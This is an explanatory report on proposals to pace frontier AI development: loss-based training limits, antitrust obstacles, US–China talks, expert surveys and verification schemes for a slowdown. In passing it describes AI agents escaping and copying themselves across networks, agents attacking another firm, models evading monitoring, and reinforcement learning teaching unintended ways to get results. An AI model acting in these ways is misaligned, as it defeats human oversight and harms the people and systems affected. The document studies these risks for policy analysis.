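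In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to go with the plan. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without restraint, and pace the frontier more generally. A law would solve the problem that Anthropic's policy describes, because each company would know that its American competitors had to follow the same rules.

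Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He relies partly on what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and some recruits choose Anthropic because of it. He asks those recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

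Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's rivals match its speed as well as its safety practices. That would be a bad trade-off if the practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are, and Amodei himself says that a company in second place can raise others' standards. How good the trade-off is depends on how much safer and how much faster Anthropic has made its rivals, and nobody has measured either effect.

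### A limit based on prediction

OpenAI made the most specific proposal for a common limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested basing the limit on how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors gauge the company's progress.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for good results on tasks such as writing code. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. For each token in a test text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

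loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that assigned probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to the correct token in three cases has a loss of 0.77. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it rises and falls with the loss.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%, but does not know what they will be. He expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to work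 less well by then.

He therefore wants developers to agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they reach a definite milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review in December. One milestone might be a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. After reaching the milestone, developers would agree on the next limit.

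A shared limit on loss appeals to rivals because loss is a number, whereas a promise to develop AI "safely" leaves each company to judge itself. The limit also applies whether humans or AI systems found the improvement. But companies' loss figures are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 1.5 on a word. If one model splits the word into two tokens, its loss per token is 0.75, and if the other splits it into three, its loss per token is 0.5. A shared limit per token would stop the second company first even though its model is no better. The companies also test on different texts, since each uses its own private code.

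Measuring loss per character on a common text would remove most of this difference. The AI Futures Project thinks a third party could fairly easily put such a text together (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The text would have to stay secret, because a company that saw it could train on it.

### Kaplan's reply

In return, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes the drawbacks in detail.

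Loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. The report gives these scores for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

The first loss figure comes from The Rupture Brief, and the comparison of o3 with GPT-4o comes from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

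A company could also deliberately make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing what the model can do. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never uses the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it. A single such token in the test text makes the model's average loss infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. It may also be unclear what counts as a trick, because a company could have honest reasons to train its models to do something other than predict the next token.

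The last drawback Kaplan names is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Rewarding a model for results can teach it to get them in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He proposes tracking three things alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would measure much of what loss doesn't, but they are harder to define. The capability scores in the table come from an index that Anthropic runs, so OpenAI would have to trust a competitor's measure or help build a neutral one.

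Larsen and colleagues accept most of the objections but would still welcome the limit, because companies could later extend an incomplete standard to reinforcement learning. They worry more about an "overhang", meaning better training methods that companies discover during a slowdown but do not yet use. Suppose a limit lasts six months and better methods would have supplied half of the progress in that time. If companies keep looking for such methods, they can apply three months' worth of progress soon after the limit ends, so the limit delays later systems by only about three months. A forecaster who added the full length of the slowdown to a predicted date would therefore overestimate the delay.

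They also think today's pretrained models might already be good enough to become a Superhuman AI Researcher through reinforcement learning alone. If so, a limit on pretraining would not prevent the step that worries them most.

The same group prefers to limit how companies use their computers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The cap would cover both stages of training, but the company would still own all its chips and could switch them back to research as soon as the cap ended.

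### What companies have done alone

By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each taken some steps without waiting for the other. Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*) and has begun working with them. OpenAI published its loss figures first, and Anthropic followed twelve days later. This kind of copying is what Amodei means by a race to the top, though publishing a graph is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

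Of the steps companies have taken, OpenAI's may have hurt its competitive position the most. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its best models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outsider who checked this. If the pause happened as described, it is evidence against the simplest model of a race, in which no company slows down alone. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked another firm, so it had reasons to stop and investigate that were unrelated to pacing.

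Neither company has accepted a limit on its general rate of progress without the other. Pachocki's limits are meant to apply to all developers, Amodei's second step needs the whole industry, and the strictest recommendations in Anthropic's policy depend on what rivals do. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei's September essay within hours. But speaking in favour of a coordinated slowdown doesn't commit anyone to anything until terms are proposed.

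The companies kept releasing new models. By 18 November, Google DeepMind had released four in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that month. The companies may still have been sincere, since some of the models released that autumn may have been developed before the September essay, and Amodei had said that progress would "still seem fast". But the releases gave forecasters no grounds for moving their dates later in response to the pacing essays.

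### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to slow down together. Competitors who agree to produce less can usually charge more, so courts treat most such agreements as illegal. A company may decide on its own to delay a product, and its rivals may independently do the same, but they take a legal risk if each delays because the others have promised to. Yet companies would need such promises to keep a slowdown stable, since a company that slows down alone gains little safety.

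Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The case will presumably depend on whether there was any agreement, and the autumn's releases would help the companies argue that there was not.

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. They may both be right, because companies can share test methods and publish loss figures without a waiver, but an agreement to limit training is much closer to what the law forbids.

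When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect companies that used safety as a pretext for fixing prices or dividing up customers. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to withdraw, but it covers only what the regulators themselves intend to do, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit, which private customers brought.

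A law that set the limit would avoid most of this problem, because companies could obey it without having to agree on anything with each other. That is an argument for the approach in Amodei's November essay, but Congress might take years to pass such a law. Until then, legal risk gives companies a defensible reason to postpone the steps that would cost them most.

### Does pacing protect the leaders?

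Critics suspect that the leading companies want to pace AI because they are leading. Trent writes that "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company already does the testing it wants the government to require of others. It was also preparing to go public when the essay appeared, and Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the offering.

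Karpf's most detailed objection concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that if evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn much less, they will eventually apply to work there. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop its client's fraud.

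METR was not paid for its assessment of Anthropic, which partly answers the point about money. The point about power still stands, because Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and controlled the redactions. Karpf concludes, however, that governments should oversee the companies, and Amodei now also wants a law requiring embedded evaluators. They disagree mainly about whether the industry should shape that law.

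Parts of Amodei's proposal would be odd choices for a company that only wanted protection. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that companies that comply should remain liable for the harm they cause. In its policy, Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. But Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This promise makes the plan easier for leading companies to accept, and the critics object to it.

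Whether pacing AI development protects the leader's advantage depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's capability is 100, its rival's is 90, and both gain 10 points a year, so the leader is one year ahead. A ceiling of 105, like the one Pachocki proposes, stops the leader after six months and the rival after eighteen. If the ceiling lasts that long, the lead disappears. A speed limit that halves both companies' progress keeps the gap at 10 points, but the rival needs two years instead of one to gain those 10 points. If the speed limit applies only to the leader, the rival catches up after two years. Amodei's "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" could mean either kind of speed limit, and a company in second place would want to know which one he means before agreeing to it.

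## How far can the United States and China agree?

By December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had promised in writing to talk regularly about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. According to an American official, their presidents have also agreed on a rule about military AI. None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, so forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown still apply.

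### The September texts

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about the technology's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same two commitments in nearly the same words but uses the term AI instead of SI.

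Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list, released a day later, did not include it. The difference probably matters little, because Trump's administration uses the term for AI in general. Taken literally, though, the term would leave a channel for superintelligence incidents with nothing to cover, since no superintelligence exists yet.

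Neither text defines an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan only days before the summit, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. It was still unclear in mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

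The missing definition matters because a government may have reasons not to give a warning. Suppose an American company's agents escape and spread to Chinese computers. A quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. But it would reveal what the company's unreleased agents can do, and that the company had lost control of them. Without an agreed threshold, an official who would rather keep quiet can decide that the incident is not serious enough to report.

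Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up that hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed a nuclear test ban but nine years before their first limits on missiles. A hotline is useful to governments whether or not they intend to limit their weapons, so the new channel is weak evidence that limits on AI will follow.

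AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### What officials said about Shenzhen

The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account presents this as Xi's opinion, and uses the word "agreed" instead for an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. It does not mention military AI, the dialogue or the incident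 channel.

The account of the military agreement comes from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and in the second, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that lost its radio link and chose its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

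*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi promised only that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put that promise in writing. The new agreement would cover much more, but the evidence for it is one side's description.

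Trump's remarks are hard to reconcile. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, he said that he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. He may have wanted guardrails on governments' use of AI but not on what companies build.

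Two further points come only from officials. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the September summit that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

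| Point | Where it comes from | On both governments' lists? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | September lists | Yes |
| Channel for incidents | September lists | Yes |
| Preventing misuse together | Wang, September | No |
| Exchanging testing methods | Bessent, 10 November | No |
| Keeping AI under human control | Xi, in China's account of Shenzhen | No |
| Joint guardrails | Trump, November | No |
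| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | No |

Even if both governments kept every promise in the table, AI could advance as fast as before. Exchanging testing methods might delay some releases, but it would not stop a company from training the next model.

### What Washington wants

The American government refuses limits mainly because it believes it is winning. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he says are being used in cyberattacks. On this view, a slowdown would weaken that defence as well as the economy.

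The administration also objects in principle to international rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). This objection would apply more to a UN agency than to a deal between two presidents, because either president could withdraw from the deal.

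The US government has reasons to talk to China. Bessent wants to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems, and a government that thinks Chinese models are dangerous should want Chinese companies to test them better. Sharing testing methods would help with that and do little to help China catch up. The US government also faces pressure at home. Brandt and Segal, researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, cite a March 2026 survey in which 74% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

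Worry about catastrophe had also put AI at the top of the September agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

### What Beijing wants

A speed limit that applied equally to both countries would preserve the American lead, which gives China a reason to refuse it. Chinese leaders may suspect that this is its purpose. Asia Times reported that, before the summit, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and predicted that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. The Commerce Department did tighten them, further restricting China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

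Bessent had kept chip controls out of the September proposal. That removed Washington's most obvious offer, which was more chips in exchange for limits on training. China might accept that trade, but American officials would presumably refuse it because China would still have the chips if the deal collapsed.

China has also long objected to intrusive inspections. In the negotiations over the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it wanted on-site inspections to be hard to start. Under the compromise, 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection. A small nuclear arsenal deters attack partly because enemies don't know where the weapons are. Data centre inspections raise a similar concern, since inspectors who counted Chinese chips would learn how far behind China was, which chips had been smuggled in and which buildings to attack in a war.

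This objection is a serious obstacle to a verified slowdown, but not to what the two governments agreed in September. A dialogue needs no inspectors, and an incident channel depends on each side reporting on itself. Because such agreements require no verification, they are the easiest to reach, but they also do the least to reassure a suspicious rival.

China also has reasons to want restraint. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not set policy, and it was about global governance, a subject on which China wants to look responsible. But the Party had little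 need to alarm its own members to impress foreigners, so the warning may reflect real concern.

China could also gain from a limit on AI capability, which would let its developers catch up. And because American models are more capable, the first serious loss of control may well happen in the United States, where the Chinese government has no say over safety.

If Trump was right that China also wanted to leave AI as it is, the two countries are in what Oye calls deadlock, and no agreement on a slowdown would suit them both. Xi's public statements don't show whether Trump was right. Xi asks for human control and for cooperation against misuse, but he has not publicly proposed a limit on what anyone may build. A leader who wanted such a limit might hide it, because looking eager would weaken his position in negotiations.

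### The UN and the summits

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence in a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules or carry out inspections, and both are limited to non-military AI. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

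The panel could still be useful without American support. Disagreement about how dangerous AI is can keep rivals racing, and a trusted scientific report could bring governments' estimates of the danger closer together. The panel could also propose a definition of an AI incident, which the two governments could adopt for their own channel. But AI companies hold much of the best evidence, and the panel cannot force them to share it.

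Agreement at the international AI summits has depended on the US government's attitude. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The summits have made more progress with companies. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to publish safety policies.

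China prefers forums that include more countries. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and in July 2026 it announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones. The partnerships may spread Chinese models and standards, but they cannot slow frontier AI development, because none of the leading developers are in those countries.

Other governments can regulate what companies sell to their citizens, and a few have more power because they host the makers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle slow AI development everywhere, but both rely on American protection and would be unlikely to cut off American companies.

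History also suggests that the two powers have to move first. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most other countries joined later.

### Many rules for the same model

Without a common agreement, a company has to follow different rules in each place. According to The Paypers' November 2026 article on New York's law, an AI developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it in California and, from January 2027, 72 hours in New York. The European Union has its own deadlines. In China, a company must register a public chatbot with the authorities and ensure that the chatbot follows the Party's political line.

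None of these reports automatically reaches the channel between Washington and Beijing. If a company told New York officials on the third day that agents had escaped, federal officials would still have to hear of it, judge how serious it was and decide whether to call China. Agents can copy themselves across the internet in much less time than that would take.

Companies facing conflicting rules can build one product that meets the strictest rule everywhere, make separate versions, or stay out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the European Union because it considered the rules there too unpredictable. Building to the strictest rule spreads that rule beyond the places that adopted it. The other two options leave countries with different products and different ideas of what is safe. All three cost money, and large companies can afford lawyers more easily than small ones.

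These rules affect forecasts less than one would expect from the amount of paperwork, because most of them cover releasing and using a model. A company that cannot yet sell its best model in Europe can still use it for research in California. Fragmented regulation could therefore delay public access to new models while barely slowing the development of the most advanced ones.

### What foreign policy experts expect

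CFR asked foreign policy experts what they expected AI governance to look like in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* describes 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Of these, 237 covered every section of the survey and 119 covered only the first two.

Respondents moved a slider between full fragmentation, where each major country has its own competing rules, and full coherence (a score of 100), where all major countries follow common rules with means of enforcement. More than 80% chose a score below 50, and 52% chose one below 30. The mean was 32 and the median 29.

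Respondents agreed much less about who would be able to build frontier AI. About 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to, and 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. Most gave scores near one end of the scale, and only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60.

This split affects how much a deal between the United States and China could achieve. If two or three actors can build frontier AI, the two governments can probably control all of them, but if dozens can, a deal would leave many developers free to continue. More than half of the respondents thus expect a world in which such a deal would not be enough.

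The survey also asked what might change these estimates. The table shows the shares of respondents who gave each answer.

| Event | Effect on AI governance | Effect on the number of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Binding international treaty | More coherent: over 70% | Fewer: 43% |
| Serious AI accident | More coherent: over 70%; little effect: 9% | Fewer: over 60% |
| US–China conflict | More fragmented: 53% | Fewer: 53% |
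| Protests against AI | More coherent: 44%; little effect: 35% | Fewer: 22%; more: 25%; little effect: 54% |

More than 60% also thought a government takeover of a leading AI company would reduce the number of frontier developers. More than 65% thought a major open-source release, or an alliance of poorer countries to share computing power, would increase the number.

The answer about treaties is true almost by definition, since a binding treaty consists of common rules, and it doesn't show that respondents thought a treaty was likely. The answer about accidents is more informative because an accident could also drive the two countries apart, as RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise suggested. A prompt warning would make such a split less likely, which is the best argument for the incident channel.

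When CFR asked what was most likely to lead to a binding agreement among many countries, the most common answer was a deal between the United States and China. Respondents expected little coherence but looked to these two governments for any improvement.

CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes, and says the results reflect expert expectations, not the views of a representative sample. Of the roughly 230 people who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older, only 1% were under 35, and 68% were men. About seven were based in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey shows almost nothing about how Chinese experts see the prospects for agreement. About 73% of respondents rated themselves familiar with international relations or global governance, but only 39% with technical developments in AI.

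At least one result varied with age. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over expected frontier AI to remain concentrated, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Weighting the three groups equally would raise the overall figure from 46% to about 49%, so respondents would still be split. The coherence scores are so heavily skewed toward the low end that age alone probably doesn't explain them. But most respondents live in a country whose government rejects global rules, which may have affected how they see other governments.

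### Forecasts of a deal

In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a US–China treaty on AI by 2030 at 20%. *AI 2040* gives its Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. The two estimates are for different events, though the figures look similar.

| Forecast | Made in | Event | Deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | US–China treaty on AI | 2030 | 20% |
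| CFR survey | April–June 2026 | Coherence score below 50 | 2035 | Over 80% of respondents |
| *AI 2040* | July 2026 | Plan A or something like it | None stated; 2028 or 2029 in the story | 5–20% |

The CFR figure is the share of people who chose a low score, not a probability. The survey's definition of full coherence requires all major countries to take part, so a low score is compatible with a verified slowdown that binds only the United States and China. Somebody who chose 30 might think a treaty between the two powers quite likely but expect India, Europe and others to keep their own rules.

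A dialogue is the easiest of these events, and it has already happened. A treaty is harder, but it could cover something narrow, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command. Plan A needs limits on AI development that each side can verify. Suppose the chance of a treaty by 2030 is 20%, that 40% of possible treaties would limit development, and that the parties could verify compliance with half of those. The chance of a verified slowdown by treaty would then be 4%, just below the range in *AI 2040*. The last two percentages are invented, but the example shows how someone could accept the Metaculus figure and still think Plan A unlikely.

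A slowdown might also happen without a treaty, because American presidents often make agreements with other countries without the Senate vote that a treaty needs. The first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers, in 1972, were in an interim agreement that was not formally a treaty. The American and Chinese presidents could similarly agree to cap training runs, and a forecaster who had bet on a treaty would lose even though the slowdown had happened.

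The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has also forecast how likely governments are to restrict the release of a model. One government can impose such restrictions by itself, for reasons unrelated to its rivals. They would make a slowdown at home more likely, but they would be poor evidence that the United States and China were about to reach a deal.

### What the autumn talks change

All three forecasts in the table predate the September summit. The CFR respondents also answered before the AI companies' employees and executives began calling for pacing, and the Metaculus figure is from before Trump's second term.

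Even without any news, the 20% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave a treaty in 2024 would have fallen, because less time remains. If the deadline is the start of 2030, the forecast covered a little over five years, and more than two of those have passed without a treaty. If the forecasters had spread the chance evenly over the period, about 12% would remain. For it to still be 20%, the yearly chance of a treaty would have to be about 70% higher than they assumed. The autumn talks are a reason to think the yearly chance has risen, but probably not by that much, since neither government has announced negotiations on a treaty.

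A rough calculation shows how much the talks should affect the chance of a verified slowdown. Suppose that chance was 10% before the talks. Suppose also that governments heading for a slowdown would have a 90% chance of first setting up a dialogue and an incident channel, and that other governments would have a 60% chance of doing so, because talking commits them to little. On this evidence alone, the chance of a verified slowdown would rise from 10% to about 14%.

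But in the autumn Trump also warned about regulation, Kratsios rejected global governance, and chip controls tightened. If such signs had a 60% chance of appearing before a slowdown and a 90% chance otherwise, they would bring the figure back down to 10%. Different guesses could move it a few points either way, but a large change would be hard to justify.

Earlier talks are a reason for caution. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting about AI in Geneva in May 2024, and did not hold another while Biden was president. The new dialogue has more high-level support, because both presidents have endorsed it in person. China has called it an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

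Time may be the bigger problem. Negotiating the 1972 missile limits took two and a half years. Talks of that length starting now would end in mid-2029, long after Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher. Diplomats can work faster when leaders insist. The final talks on the 1963 test ban took less than two weeks, but they followed nearly five years of negotiations, and the treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

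Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. If they put the military agreement in writing there, or define what counts as an incident, forecasters could expect more agreements like it. Forecasters would need to see the two governments discussing limits on training or computing power before making a slowdown much more likely in their forecasts, and neither government has publicly offered to discuss such limits.

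## What would keep a slowdown agreement from collapsing?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would suspect the other of cheating. To keep the agreement from collapsing, they would have to locate the chips that could train dangerous AI and check how the owners used them. They would also have to detect cheating before it succeeded and ensure that any government tempted to cheat had more to lose than to gain.

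How reliable detection must be depends on what a government could gain by cheating and lose if caught. Suppose it gains *G* by secretly building superintelligence and loses *L* if its rival finds out in time. Keeping the deal is then the better choice if the chance of discovery is above *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is 67% if the gain is twice the loss and 95% if it is 20 times the loss. Inspections raise the chance of discovery, and a threat to destroy the violator's data centres raises *L*. Fear of losing control of a superintelligence lowers *G*, so inspections that would deter two governments with that fear might not be enough if both were confident of keeping control.

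Two groups have designed detailed agreements. The AI Futures Project wants AI development to continue slowly under inspection, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants it to stop.

### Slower development under inspection

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the AI Futures Project's plan would work. The two governments first take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories can make them, so inspectors can check that the factories sell only to licensed customers. The governments then trace existing chips and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors monitor the other. The usual companies keep training models there, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together.

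The world would keep accumulating chips during the slowdown, so the plan needs a way to undo the build-up if the deal fails. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research group Forethought, describes the safeguard. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without bombing the other's territory. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country to keep running.

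The monitoring itself would be cheap. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, estimates that the first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Those figures presumably exclude the cost of moving chips and building in Mongolia.

Much of the equipment needed to monitor an agreement does not exist yet. According to Astral Codex Ten, it will probably take one or two years to develop, so engineers should start soon if a president might seek a deal in 2028. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes faster work on verification among measures that would have few downsides even if automated AI research turned out not to be dangerous.

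### A halt to large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would limit the number of operations used to train an AI model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many operations to train.

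Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster could make little progress.

Inspectors first check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. They need constant physical access because chips that can produce tamper-proof records of their own use are still in early development. The treaty also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines the inspections. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

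| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | A shared capability ceiling that rises, then stops for some years at the level of top human experts | No training above 10²⁴ operations |
| Research | Companies publish it, and governments ban dangerous techniques | Governments ban research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Chips | Many more, in inspected data centres | Inspectors track old and new chips |
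| Costs its authors name | Single-digit billions at first, then 0.1–1% per data centre | Lost benefits of AI, losses for industry and investors, the American lead |
| Technology still missing | Monitoring devices and secure remote shutdown | Tamper-resistant controls on chips |
| Length | About a decade | Potentially decades |

MIRI's limits are set in numbers of operations, which are easier to define than the level of capability that Plan A caps. But Plan A gives companies and voters more reason to support the deal, because it lets AI keep improving.

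### Could inspectors find 98.5% of the chips?

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors would find others through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

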